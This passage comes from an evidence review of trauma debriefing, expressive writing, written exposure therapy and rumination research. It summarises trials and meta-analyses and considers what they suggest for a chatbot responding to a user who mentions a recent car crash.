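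Tuckey and Scott came closest to testing debriefing on the people Mitchell intended it for. They randomly assigned fire brigades, with 67 volunteers in all, to debriefing, stress education or screening without treatment. Debriefing had no significant effect on PTSD symptoms or general distress. The debriefed firefighters drank less alcohol than those who only had screening, and had a better quality of life than those who had education. Each benefit appeared in comparison with only one of the other two groups, so both may be due to chance. Both researchers were consultants to the fire service.

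Of the five trials, only Grundlingh's found a significant harm. It was small, the participants had heard about violence but not experienced it, and they had more than one session. Grundlingh and colleagues suspected that the debriefing had made people more aware of their stress and therefore more willing to report it.

Across the randomised trials, Stileman and Jones found an SMD of −0.05, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.10. This is consistent with a small average benefit or harm, but not with an average effect near the 0.55 in the burns trial. When they included controlled studies without random assignment, the SMD was −0.11 (−0.28 to 0.07). Studies that only compared the same people before and after a debriefing gave −1.78, a very large apparent benefit that is probably mostly natural recovery.

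Stileman and Jones think the Cochrane verdict, that debriefing was equivalent to or worse than no treatment, may have been premature. They point to a significant benefit in studies of single sessions (−0.19, interval −0.37 to −0.02). But this was the only significant result among many subgroup comparisons, and it relies partly on studies in which people chose whether to attend. Their average for the randomised trials is quite consistent with debriefing being equivalent to no treatment.

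### How debriefing might do harm

The harm is uncertain, so any explanation of its cause is too. The proposed causes still matter because each would make different kinds of conversation risky.

One idea is that recounting a trauma raises arousal in people who are already highly aroused. Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that this could disrupt how the brain stores the memory, and that reliving the event could also leave people feeling less in control. Several studies have found that people with a fast heart rate or other signs of arousal soon after a trauma are more likely to develop PTSD. The evidence that debriefing adds to this risk comes from the subgroup of 59 people described above, but the trial assessed their symptoms by interview and did not measure their arousal during the session. Rose and colleagues also raise Bisson's worry that a single session ends too soon for the distress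 to fade.

A second possibility, also raised by the Oxford researchers, is that debriefing interrupts recovery. Some people may cope by resting and distancing themselves from the event for a while. If so, early debriefing should be worse than late debriefing. The trials in Wales and Oxford, which found signs of harm, held most sessions within about a week, while the crime and Amsterdam trials, which found no overall effect, held them after two or three weeks. But a 2001 trial by Campfield and Hills, of 77 employees of petrol stations, fast-food outlets and similar businesses, found a large difference in the opposite direction. Two weeks after debriefing, those debriefed within 10 hours had an average symptom score of 6.9, compared with 33.1 for those who had waited more than 48 hours. That gap, about 2.6 standard deviations, is hard to believe for a single session, and the trial had no group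 without debriefing. Together, these trials are too weak a basis for concluding much about timing.

Debriefing might also suggest symptoms to people. Someone who hears that nightmares are common after a crash may start to watch for them, or may come to see ordinary distress as an illness. The trials test this fairly directly, and the results are mostly reassuring. In Amsterdam, people given the educational debriefing, which included all the teaching about symptoms, did no worse than people given no debriefing. In the crime trial, people who had only education had slightly lower trauma scores after six months than those who also had a debriefing (10.9 against 13.8), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Grundlingh's result is the main contrary evidence. So a chatbot that explains common reactions to a crash probably poses less risk than one that asks the user to relive it.

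Some people worry that a professional session displaces support from family and friends. If the woman who was in the crash tells a chatbot everything, she may not ring her sister. This is plausible, but the debriefing trials barely tested it, since the outcomes Rose and colleagues pooled were symptoms, daily functioning and dropout. Patients in Oxford were advised to keep talking, which should have led to more conversations with relatives, yet they still did no better. The concern may be more serious for a chatbot, which is available every evening, than for a debriefer who visits once.

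Rose and colleagues also raise the possibility that shame plays a part. A person who feels ashamed of something they did or failed to do during the event may find it painful to go through the story, especially if they leave that part out. The reviewers knew of no direct evidence that shame causes PTSD, but because of this possibility they suggested letting people tell the story in their own way, without a professional insisting on taking them back through the event. This would mean listening to what people disclose without prompting them much.

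### What replaced debriefing

The British military soon banned single-session debriefing, and England's health service and the World Health Organization advised against it. The military replaced debriefing with Trauma Risk Management, in which trained colleagues give information, assess who is at risk and refer people whose distress doesn't fade. NICE, which advises England's health service, tells clinicians in its 2018 guideline not to offer debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD.

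Rose and colleagues recommended "screen and treat", in which services check on people after a few weeks and treat those who have developed a disorder, rather than giving everyone a session. The reasoning is that most people recover naturally, so a session for everyone mostly reaches people who don't need it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that about 75% of trauma survivors have no long-term distress and that about 10% develop chronic problems. Treatment for those who do need it is longer than debriefing. Sijbrandij and colleagues cite programmes of four or five sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for people with acute symptoms. A later meta-analysis, *Early psychological intervention following recent trauma*, described the benefits of early therapies of this kind as clinically important.

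Many organisations now use psychological first aid in the first hours and days after a traumatic event. According to *A Rapid Realist Review of Group Psychological First Aid for Humanitarian Workers*, it developed as an alternative to debriefing and aims to promote safety, calm, a sense of being able to cope, contact with other people, and hope. The helper asks what people need, gives practical help and puts them in touch with relatives or services. *Effectiveness of a stepped-care programme of WHO psychological interventions in migrant populations* describes a version that lasts 30 to 45 minutes. Helpers don't have to discuss the event, and they listen to people "without pressuring them to talk". People may still tell them what happened, but helpers don't press for memories or feelings. A chatbot following the same rule could ask the woman whether she was hurt and then write her email.

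The evidence for psychological first aid is thinner than its popularity suggests. *The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid as a Therapeutic Intervention* covers five trials that measured PTSD symptoms. In one, people who received psychological first aid were doing better after a month than people who received education. In another, they did as well as people who received established treatments. The most rigorous trial found no significant effect. Figueroa and Marín, who are paid to teach the method, discuss their own 2022 randomised trial in *Psychological first aid has been accumulating evidence of effectiveness and safety*. In that trial, the method reduced early symptoms but did not prevent PTSD. The rule against pressing people to talk is a sensible precaution drawn from the debriefing trials, but nobody has shown that the rule itself improves recovery.

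Offering everyone more sessions doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Cochrane's *Multiple session early psychological interventions for prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (2019, by Bisson, Kenardy and others) covers 27 trials with 3,963 people. Three to six months after treatment, the risk of PTSD was 38% lower than with usual care (risk ratio 0.62, confidence interval 0.41 to 0.93). But this result is low-certainty evidence from five trials, and there was no significant difference straight after treatment or at 7 to 12 months. The reviewers advised against offering such programmes to everyone exposed to a trauma. None of the 27 trials reported on adverse events, although the dispute over debriefing had been about harm for two decades.

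*Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bandelow, 2026) summarises the newest guidelines, in which 33 international experts still strongly advise against debriefing and warn that it "may worsen symptomatology". They give internet-based therapy the same grade because it did no better than active comparison treatments, so the grade alone doesn't indicate harm. Bandelow also writes that people who have been through severe trauma need supportive conversations with health workers, family and friends.

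Recent reviews of workplace programmes are similarly cautious. Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg (2026), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma*, reviewed 28 studies of employees who work with distressing material and found neutral to adverse results for debriefing. Staff reported more favourably on supervision and informal support. The underlying studies remain weak. Only one of the six in *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams*, a 2025 review, was rated high quality.

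Meanwhile, another kind of single session has gained acceptance. O'Neill, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, describe brief programmes that teach a skill, such as solving a problem or coping with a feeling, and can often be completed alone online. An overview of 24 systematic reviews of such programmes found benefits in 20, for problems ranging from anxiety to alcohol use. O'Neill and colleagues blame the failure of debriefing partly on emotional processing that came before people were ready for it. They think voluntary, skills-based sessions could avoid this mistake, but researchers have so far done little to test them soon after a trauma.

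## Writing about painful experiences and planned exposure, 1986 to today

In November 1983, the year Mitchell described debriefing, two psychologists in Dallas tried a more private way of recounting painful experiences. Their students wrote about traumatic events in their own lives, and nobody replied to what they wrote. In this method, now called expressive writing, people write privately about their deepest thoughts and feelings on an upsetting event, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on several days. Researchers have run well over a hundred trials of expressive writing, whereas Cochrane found only 15 of single-session debriefing. Exposure therapy goes further and has patients with PTSD return to the same memory repeatedly. If recounting a painful experience were harmful in itself, both methods should make people worse.

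### The 1986 experiment

Pennebaker and Beall (1986), in *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, randomly assigned 46 psychology students to four groups. Each student wrote alone in a closed cubicle for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. The control group described trivial things, such as their shoes or living room. Students in the other three groups wrote about a traumatic experience they chose, either the same one every evening or a new one each time. One group wrote only about their feelings, one only about the facts, and one about both. All the students marked their essays with a number instead of a name and left them in a box.

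Some of the essays were harrowing. One woman wrote that she had taught her brother to sail and that he drowned on his first solo outing. But the most common subjects were deaths (27%, including those of pets), break-ups (20%) and fights involving parents or friends (16%). Only 5% of the essays were about car accidents and 3% about sexual abuse, so many of these events were milder than the ones that led to debriefing.

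| | Trivial topics (12 students) | Feelings only (12) | Facts only (11) | Facts and feelings (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in negative mood after writing | −1.0 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +3.8 |
| Visits to the health centre for illness, 11 weeks before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Visits for illness, 6 months after | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.54 |

The mood score adds up seven feelings, such as sadness and guilt, that students rated from 1 to 7 just before and just after writing. Those who wrote about both the facts and their feelings felt worst afterwards. Yet they were the only group whose visits to the health centre didn't increase. (Some increase was likely, because the period after the experiment was more than twice as long as the one before it.)

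These averages are based on very little data. The students who wrote about facts and feelings made about six visits between them in six months, compared with 16 in the control group. Two or three students who were often ill could account for most of that gap, and the test for a difference between the groups gave p = 0.055. Pennebaker and Beall had also told everyone at the end that writing might be good for their health, which could have put some students off seeing a doctor. They called the results "promising rather than definitive".

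In Dallas, writing about the facts alone was not particularly upsetting and brought little or no benefit. Including feelings made the writing upsetting, but any benefit seemed to depend on it. In the Amsterdam trial of debriefing, by contrast, going over feelings in detail seemed to be what made some people worse.

### Why writing might help

Pennebaker and Beall suspected that keeping a painful experience to oneself takes physical effort, which adds to stress and eventually causes illness. They expected that writing about the experience would end that effort and improve health over the following months. The students felt worse straight after writing, whereas a simpler version of the idea, in which people just vent their feelings, predicts that they should feel better. Those who wrote only about their feelings went on to make slightly more visits to the health centre than the control group.

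Another explanation is that writing turns jumbled memories into a story. In work that Smyth and colleagues describe, the people whose health or grades improved had used few words about causes and insights, such as "because" and "understand", at first and many by the last day. They note that this is only a correlation, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to explain what happened.

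*The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* describes an experiment by the psychologist Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues that gives the idea some support. They had some students write about their worst experience and others only think about it, for the same amount of time. Four weeks later, the writers were more satisfied with their lives and reported better health. Perhaps writing imposes an order that thinking lacks. But the difference could also mean that thinking about the event did harm and writing had no effect.

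Writing may also work the way exposure therapy does. A memory that someone confronts repeatedly, without anything bad happening, should gradually upset them less. Blood pressure in the 1986 experiment fits this account, because in the group that wrote about facts and feelings it rose a good deal during the first session but fell moderately during later ones. Mood does not fit, because across the experiment the drop in mood after writing grew from one evening to the next.

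*Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) cites reviews suggesting that all three processes contribute to the benefits but none fully explains them. The benefits may be small, though, because estimates of them have shrunk a great deal since the early trials.

### How the estimate shrank

*Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998) pooled 13 randomised trials with 806 healthy people. The outcomes ranged from mood to immune function and university grades, all measured at least a month after the writing. The standardised mean difference was 0.47 in favour of writing, which would put the average person who wrote about a trauma ahead of about 68% of the control group. Pennebaker co-wrote eight of the 13 papers, but the effects were slightly larger in the other five, so his involvement doesn't explain the result.

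Later analyses were less encouraging. According to Reinhold's summary, Frisina and colleagues (2004) pooled nine trials in people with physical or mental health problems and found a small benefit for physical health (effect size 0.21) but no significant benefit for psychological health. Mogk and colleagues (2006) combined healthy people and patients and found no effect on most physical or psychological outcomes.

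The largest analysis came in the same year. Frattaroli (2006), in *Experimental disclosure and its moderators*, gathered 146 randomised studies and reported the average effect as a correlation, r = 0.075. A correlation of this kind measures how closely a person's group goes with their outcome. For two groups of equal size, it converts to an SMD like this:

SMD = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.150 / 0.997 ≈ 0.15

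That is about a third of Smyth's estimate. With an SMD of 0.15, the average person who wrote would be ahead of only 56% of the control group.

Reinhold and colleagues then looked only at depressive symptoms, in 39 trials with 4,009 physically healthy adults who had not been selected for trauma or PTSD. At the first follow-up, on average about six months after the writing, they found no clear difference between the writers and the controls. The estimated benefit was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from a harm of 0.09 to a benefit of 0.16.

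The table collects these estimates and two others. A positive number means that people were better off after expressive writing.

| Meta-analysis | People studied | Outcome | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth, 1998 | Healthy people, mostly students | Health, mood and functioning | 0.47 |
| Frisina and colleagues, 2004 | People with health problems | Physical health | 0.21 |
| Frattaroli, 2006 | Healthy people and patients | All outcomes | 0.15 |
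| Travagin and colleagues, 2015 | Adolescents | All outcomes | 0.13 |
| Reinhold and colleagues, 2018 | Physically healthy adults | Depression | 0.03 |
| Guo, 2023 | Healthy people and people with mild symptoms | Depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 |

The adolescent figure comes from *How Effective Are Expressive Writing Interventions for Adolescents?* (Travagin, Margola and Revenson, 2015). The newest figure comes from *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (Guo, 2023), which pooled 31 trials with 4,012 people. Guo's interval for the benefit, 0.04 to 0.21, excludes zero but overlaps heavily with Reinhold's, and both intervals are compatible with a true benefit of about 0.1. Guo found a benefit only at later follow-ups, whereas Reinhold and colleagues found a very small one (0.09) immediately after the last session and nothing clear later,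 so both the size and the timing of any benefit are uncertain.

Results in particular groups are similarly uneven. Oh and Kim pooled 14 trials with 1,718 patients in *The Effects of Expressive Writing Interventions for Patients With Cancer* and found slightly milder cancer symptoms but no significant psychological benefit. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 review, reports more favorable results for depression and symptoms of trauma, but less favorable ones for anxiety. In one of its studies, average depression scores fell from 3.93 to 3.03, while anxiety scores barely changed, from 7.39 to 7.32. The fall in depression scores is modest, and without a comparison group it could be natural recovery.

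None of this is evidence that writing about painful experiences harms people on average, and Reinhold's figures are fairly strong evidence against it. When Reinhold and colleagues left out one trial with an implausibly large benefit, the estimate became a harm of 0.01, with an interval from a benefit of 0.03 to a harm of 0.06. Those numbers are very hard to reconcile with an average harm anywhere near the 0.26 that Cochrane reported for debriefing at 6 to 13 months. Writing could still harm a small minority without the harm showing in the average.

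### What seems to change the effect

Researchers have looked for the conditions under which writing helps more, which statisticians call moderators. Their answers often contradict each other.

The number of sessions made no difference in Smyth's analysis or Guo's, but Frattaroli found that more and longer sessions helped. Reinhold and colleagues found that each additional session increased the benefit by 0.03. If that figure held beyond the usual three or four sessions, people would need about six more to reach even a small benefit of 0.2.

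The findings on spacing are less consistent. Smyth found larger effects when sessions were spread over a longer period, Frattaroli found no difference, and Guo found larger effects when sessions were only one to three days apart. The findings on sex also conflict: Smyth found larger effects in studies with more men, while Reinhold found larger effects in studies with more women. These meta-analyses cover much of the same literature, so chance probably explains a good part of their disagreement about the direction of these effects.

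The time since the event might matter more for chatbots, since a user may mention something that happened last night. Smyth's figures are weak evidence that writing about recent events helps more. The benefit for psychological well-being was 0.99 when people had to write about a current trauma, 0.56 when they had to write about a past one, and only 0.18 when they could choose either. A mixture of current and past traumas should give a result between the first two, so differences between the studies must be distorting the comparison. Many of the "current traumas" were also the difficulties of starting university, which is very different from a crash the night before.

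The effect of privacy is hard to isolate because privacy is part of the standard method. The students in Dallas wrote behind closed doors, and researchers usually promise to keep the writing confidential. Writers also decide how far to go. Pennebaker and Beall noticed that students often followed a particularly emotional essay with a surprisingly superficial one, as if some were taking a rest. Nobody asked them follow-up questions. A chatbot's follow-up questions take away some of this control, so the weak reassurance from these trials applies better to a user who chooses to write than to one whom a chatbot keeps questioning.

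### People who did worse

Almost everyone feels worse for a while after writing about trauma. Smyth found that distress rose by 0.84 standard deviations immediately afterwards, nearly twice the supposed long-term benefit. The size of the rise was unrelated to how much people later gained. So a user who becomes upset while describing a crash to a chatbot may not have been harmed, but their distress doesn't show that the conversation is helping either.

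The distress from writing about painful experiences usually passes quickly. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain*, a 2026 review, found modest, short-lived benefits and distress that sometimes lasted for days or weeks. In the trial *Feasibility and acceptability of expressive writing with postpartum women*, new mothers rated expressive writing as both more positive and more negative than writing about neutral topics, but neither this result nor the review's shows lasting harm.

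The best-known evidence of lasting harm comes from *Expressive writing can impede emotional recovery following marital separation* (Sbarra, Boals and colleagues, 2013), a study that randomly assigned 90 recently separated adults to one of three writing tasks. One group did ordinary expressive writing about their thoughts and feelings. Another told the story of their marriage and its end. The control group wrote about their day, including details such as when the alarm woke them and what they had for breakfast.

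Before the writing began, the researchers measured how much each person brooded and how actively they were searching for meaning in the separation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It was a dark and stormy divorce*, they expected people who did a lot of either to benefit most, especially from telling a story. Instead, up to nine months later, those who were searching for meaning had significantly worse emotional outcomes after either kind of expressive writing than after writing about their day. The University of Arizona's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some, UA Study Finds* reports a similar result for people who brooded a lot. Those who brooded little did about equally well in all three groups.

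The result is also a problem for the idea that writing works by helping people form a story. The people who most wanted to make sense of their separation did badly even when the researchers gave them a structure for doing so.

Sbarra and colleagues suggest that people who search for meaning often don't find it, and that writing may deepen their sense of futility. They also wonder whether the separation was still too raw. Dwelling on distress without making progress is called rumination, and the next section covers that process.

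It's less clear that expressive writing did harm in the sense used here, because the trial had no group that wrote nothing. In the control group, the people searching for meaning ended up with the lowest distress of all. The researchers suggest that writing about lunch and laundry may have helped them return to ordinary life. If so, expressive writing might have left people no worse off than writing nothing. The estimates are also rough, because each group had about 30 people and only some of them were searching for meaning.

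The comparison with an ordinary task is relevant to a chatbot, though, because the woman who mentions her crash came for help with an email. If attention to everyday matters mildly helps someone who would otherwise brood, helping her with the email may do her more good than asking about the crash. One trial about divorce is weak evidence for this, but its result is consistent with those for the more distressed subgroups in the Oxford and Amsterdam debriefing trials.

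### How exposure therapy works

People with PTSD tend to avoid reminders of what happened. This brings relief but keeps them from learning that the memory itself is safe. In exposure therapy, the patient instead goes back to the memory on purpose and stays with it, and nothing terrible follows. Reinhold and colleagues distinguish two effects. In habituation, the patient reacts less strongly as the memory becomes familiar. In extinction, the patient learns that remembering doesn't lead to the consequences they fear, and a calmer response replaces the old one.

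The best-known version for PTSD is prolonged exposure, which the psychologist Edna Foa developed. A course is usually 8 to 15 weekly sessions of up to 90 minutes each. The therapist begins by assessing the patient, explaining why avoidance keeps PTSD going and warning that the work will be upsetting. Together they list safe places and activities the patient has been avoiding, such as driving past the site of an accident, and the patient starts to face them between sessions.

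After that, the patient closes their eyes and describes the trauma aloud in the present tense, including what they saw, felt and thought. They repeat the account, typically for 30 to 45 minutes in total, and rate their distress every few minutes. They then discuss the experience with the therapist, and listen to a recording of the account at home. In later sessions they concentrate on the worst moments. If the treatment succeeds, a story that was almost unbearable is sad or unpleasant but manageable by the end.

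Written exposure therapy, developed by the psychologists Denise Sloan and Brian Marx, is much shorter, with five sessions. In the first, the therapist explains PTSD and the reasons for the treatment, then asks the patient to write about the trauma by hand for 30 minutes, describing in detail the event and their thoughts and feelings at the time. In the next sessions the patient writes about the same event again, often concentrating on the worst part, and later about how it has affected their life. After each writing period, the therapist briefly asks how it went and encourages the patient not to push the memories away during the week. The therapist reads the account before the next session, mainly to check that the patient is following the instructions.

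### Trials of written exposure

In 2011, Sloan, Marx and a colleague published a trial of expressive writing with 42 young adults who had PTSD. Those who wrote about their trauma using the standard method improved no more than those who wrote about neutral topics, and they showed no physical sign of getting used to the memory. Sloan and Marx therefore made the writing sessions longer, added more of them, and had patients write about the same event throughout.

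Their 2012 trial tested written exposure therapy on 46 people with PTSD who had been in road accidents. Some were treated straight away and the others went on a waiting list. After 6 weeks and again after 18, the treated group had much milder symptoms, and significantly fewer of them still had PTSD. Only 9% dropped out of treatment. Debriefing had brought no such benefit after road accidents in Oxford.

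A waiting list controls for natural recovery, but not for the effects of seeing a therapist and expecting to get better. Sloan and colleagues ran a harder test in 2018, comparing written exposure with cognitive processing therapy, an established treatment in which patients examine and revise their beliefs about the trauma. The 126 participants had either five sessions of written exposure or 12 of cognitive processing therapy. Before the trial, the researchers decided that a difference of less than 10 points on an 80-point PTSD scale would count as "no worse". The largest difference was 4.3 points, at 24 weeks, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to just under 10, so written exposure met the criterion, though only narrowly at that point. Of the patients in written exposure, 6% dropped out, compared with 40% in cognitive processing therapy.

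In 2023 they reported a comparison of written exposure with prolonged exposure in 178 military veterans. Written exposure was again no worse by their criterion, and fewer patients left it early (about 13%, against 36%). Some of that gap is unsurprising, since 5 to 7 sessions are easier to complete than 8 to 15. But the low dropout is evidence against the idea that most patients can't stand to recount a trauma in detail.

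Studies by other teams support the same conclusion. *Writing therapy for posttraumatic stress* (Van Emmerik, Reijntjes and Kamphuis, 2013) pooled trials of writing therapies and found a large benefit (SMD 0.81), according to Reinhold and colleagues. Trained therapists delivered these programmes, which may explain why they worked so much better than writing alone. But the participants were also more unwell, so they had more room to improve.

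### What debriefing lacked

| | Debriefing in Oxford | Written exposure therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Injured people with some psychological symptoms | People with a diagnosis of PTSD |
| When | Mostly one or two days after the accident | At least a month after the event, often years |
| Recounting | One session of about an hour | Five sessions, each with 30 minutes of writing |
| Afterwards | A leaflet and advice to keep talking | Another session with the same therapist |

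The diagnosis may be the most important difference. Someone who still has PTSD months after a crash is past the period of fastest recovery. They have more to gain from treatment than someone who is shaken the day after, and treatment has less natural recovery to disrupt.

Repetition is central to the theory of exposure, and debriefing didn't include any. A patient who recounts a trauma once may learn only that doing so is horrible, while one who recounts it four or five times has several chances to discover that the horror fades. The failure of standard expressive writing in the 2011 trial fits this explanation, but written exposure also added education and longer sessions, so its better results can't be attributed to repetition alone.

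Defenders of exposure have often said that each session must be long enough for patients' distress to fall, and Bisson worried that debriefing didn't allow enough time for this. But a debriefing in Oxford lasted about an hour, twice as long as the writing in a session of written exposure. Although only part of that hour was spent recounting the experience, session length alone can't explain why written exposure helped and debriefing didn't. What happens between sessions may matter more, if people return to the memory a week later and find it less frightening than they expected.

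Follow-up lets a therapist notice that a patient is sleeping badly or has started drinking, and slow down or change the treatment. The person who ran a single debriefing usually couldn't do this. A chatbot can't either, unless the user comes back and mentions the crash again.

Nobody has run a trial that removes these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Patients in exposure therapy also know in advance that they will revisit the trauma, why it might help, and that they may feel worse before they feel better. The woman who wanted an email to her manager has agreed to none of this, and one question about what she remembers most would give her the upsetting part of exposure without the rest of the treatment.

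## Rumination, co-rumination and venting, 1991 to today

The trial with recently separated adults suggested that expressive writing may not suit people who already brood a lot. Rumination means dwelling passively on distress, and people can do it alone or with a friend who keeps the conversation on the problem. A chatbot can keep the conversation there for as long as the user likes, so it matters whether rumination worsens distress or is just something unhappy people do.

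### Eight minutes of rumination

In 1991 the American psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema set out her response styles theory, according to which ruminating makes a low mood last longer and get worse. Someone who ruminates may wonder why she can't get going, or what will happen if she can't face work tomorrow, without deciding to do anything about it. Nolen-Hoeksema thought it better to do something pleasant or absorbing first, such as going for a run, and to tackle the problem once the mood has lifted. Many people believe instead that looking inward when they are low will help them understand themselves and find solutions.

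She and her colleagues tested the theory by getting people to ruminate in a laboratory. *Effects of Ruminative and Distracting Responses to Depressed Mood* (Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema, 1998) describes the usual method. Its first study had 72 students, of whom 38 had scored above 16 on a depression questionnaire and 34 below 5. The researchers told the students that the study was about imagination, and asked them to spend eight minutes thinking about 45 prompts. In the rumination group, the prompts included "why your body feels this way", "trying to understand your feelings" and "why you turned out this way". The distraction group thought about, for example, clouds forming in the sky or the expression on the Mona Lisa's face. None of the rumination prompts asked for negative thoughts, and judges who weren't feeling low rated the two sets as equally neutral.

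The effect of the prompts depends on how people feel beforehand. Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) write that rumination consistently leaves people who are already low in a worse mood than distraction does, but makes no such difference for other people. In the 1998 study, students who were already low and had ruminated also later recalled more negative events from their lives than low students who had thought about clouds.

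Rumination also impairs problem solving. *The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination* (Lyubomirsky and Tkach, 2003) describes an experiment in which students imagined difficulties, such as a friend who seems to be avoiding them, and wrote down what they would do. Low students who had just ruminated came up with less effective solutions than low students who had distracted themselves. In another experiment, low students who ruminated found good solutions to their own problems, such as spending less money, but were less likely to carry them out. After eight minutes of distraction, however, low students were no more pessimistic than students who had not been low to begin with.

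These experiments were randomised, so the prompts very probably caused the differences. But most of the experiments compared rumination with distraction, which improves a low mood, rather than with leaving people alone. Lyubomirsky and Tkach write that rumination "maintain[s] or enhance[s]" a depressed mood, so in some of the experiments it may have left people's mood unchanged rather than made it worse. The researchers also measured its effects minutes later, so the experiments provide little evidence about lasting harm.

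The prompts resemble what a sympathetic chatbot might ask, although the students had no one to reply to. In *Rumination Versus Distraction*, researchers gave the task to pairs of people, and the usual difference between the two conditions disappeared. A companion may offset the effect of ruminating, or pairs may just follow the prompts less closely, and one study isn't enough to establish which.

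The order in which people ruminate and distract themselves may also matter. UMaine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which participants watched an upsetting film clip. Those who distracted themselves straight afterwards were better at finding solutions than those who ruminated first, whatever they did next. If that holds outside the laboratory, a chatbot would do better to write the woman's email before discussing the crash.

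### Does it last?

Researchers can't randomly assign people to ruminate for months, so they measure the habit with a questionnaire and follow people over time. In 1989, students at Stanford University happened to answer questions about how they responded to low moods two weeks before a large earthquake hit the San Francisco area. Lyubomirsky and Tkach report that students who tended to ruminate were more depressed than the others 10 days and seven weeks after the earthquake, even allowing for their mood beforehand. Relatives who had cared for a dying patient were also more depressed six months after the death if they were prone to ruminate.

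People reported the habit before the earthquake, so the earthquake can't have caused it. But something else, such as earlier depression or a difficult home life, might have caused both the habit and the later depression.

Later evidence has also changed the theory, which was originally about how long a depression lasts. Nolen-Hoeksema and two colleagues wrote in *Rethinking Rumination* (2008) that rumination predicts who will become depressed more consistently than it predicts how long the depression will last.

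Some of the link may come from the questionnaire itself. One item asks how often people think about how sad they feel, and anyone with depression is likely to answer "often". In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) removed 12 items like this from the original 22 and looked again at the answers of 1,130 Californian adults, interviewed twice, a year apart. The remaining ten items fell into two groups. Five concerned brooding, with thoughts such as "Why do I have problems other people don't have?", and five concerned reflection, such as writing down one's thoughts and analysing them.

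| | Correlation with depression at the time | Correlation with depression a year later | Link with later depression, allowing for earlier depression and the other habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Reflection | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

People who brooded tended to be more depressed a year later, while people who reflected were, if anything, very slightly less depressed. The figures in the last column are small. A brooding score one standard deviation higher predicted a depression score only 0.16 standard deviations higher a year later. People who were more depressed at the first interview also brooded and reflected more at the second, so depression may cause rumination as well as result from it. According to *How do Rumination and Social Problem Solving Intensify Depression*, several later studies also found that brooding predicts more depression and that reflection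 predicts less or makes no difference, but at least one did not.

### Asking why and asking how

Reflection and brooding can start from the same question. "Why am I so upset about this?" might lead one person to an explanation and another to a list of their own faults.

The British psychologist Edward Watkins argues that the difference lies partly in how abstractly people think. Abstract thinking deals with causes, meanings and implications ("Why does this always happen to me?"), while concrete thinking deals with how a particular event unfolded and what to do next. In one of his experiments, people who had just failed at a task wrote about either why they felt as they did or how they had felt from moment to moment. Twelve hours later, people prone to rumination were in a worse mood than others if they had written about why, but not if they had written about how. Watkins and Michelle Moulds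 also found that depressed patients were better at solving social problems after thinking about themselves concretely rather than abstractly.

By this account, asking the woman what the crash means to her is riskier than asking how she will get to work tomorrow. But concrete questions are not always safe. In the emotional debriefing in Amsterdam, people reconstructed the event in detail, and those who were already on edge seemed to do worse for a while. The concrete questions Watkins recommends are usually about how to understand and handle a specific problem, whereas "What do you remember most?" takes her back to the worst moment without giving her a problem to solve.

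Asking why is not always harmful either. The psychologists Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk study self-distancing, in which people look at their own experience as an observer would. In experiments published in 2008, they asked people to recall a time when they had felt depressed and to analyse their feelings. Some relived the event through their own eyes, and others pictured it from a distance. The second group recounted less of what had happened, reinterpreted it more, and felt less depressed afterwards. Distraction worked equally well at first, but a week later, people who had analysed the event from a distance were less depressed when they thought about it again than those who had distracted themselves.

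This complicates Nolen-Hoeksema's advice. Distraction gives quick relief, but people who only distract themselves may find the memory just as painful the next time they recall it. Reappraisal, changing how one feels about an event by interpreting it differently, seems to help for longer. But Kross and Ayduk's participants were mostly recalling ordinary unhappy experiences, and it's less clear that someone could step back from a serious crash the morning after.

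### Friends who dwell on problems together

Co-rumination is a conversation in which two parties go over problems and bad feelings at length, each encouraging the other to continue. The American psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term in 2002, in a study of 608 pupils in grades three to nine (roughly ages 8 to 15). Girls co-ruminated more than boys. Pupils who co-ruminated more with a friend had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

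That study collected data only once, so Rose and two colleagues followed another 813 pupils for six months and published the results in 2007. Among girls, co-rumination predicted closer friendships six months later, but also rising depression and anxiety. Among boys, it predicted only closer friendships. Girls who had more symptoms or closer friendships at the start also went on to co-ruminate more, so the influence seemed to run in both directions.

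*Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* reports that for each standard deviation of additional co-rumination, depression scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher and anxiety scores 0.19 higher, after adjusting for the teenagers' earlier distress. Support from a best friend was associated with lower scores, by about the same amount. But the researchers used measures of co-rumination and support taken at the same time as the later symptoms, so teenagers who had recently become unhappy might simply have had more to talk about.

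Other results are less worrying. *Clarifying co-rumination* followed 83 girls in early adolescence and found that co-rumination was associated with depressive symptoms but did not predict any change in them. With so few girls, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the ones above. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, studied co-rumination with online friends among 526 adolescents. Very socially anxious teenagers tended to become more depressed over time, but less so if they co-ruminated online. People who find it hard to talk to anyone in person may otherwise talk to nobody, and some people who confide in chatbots are probably in that position.

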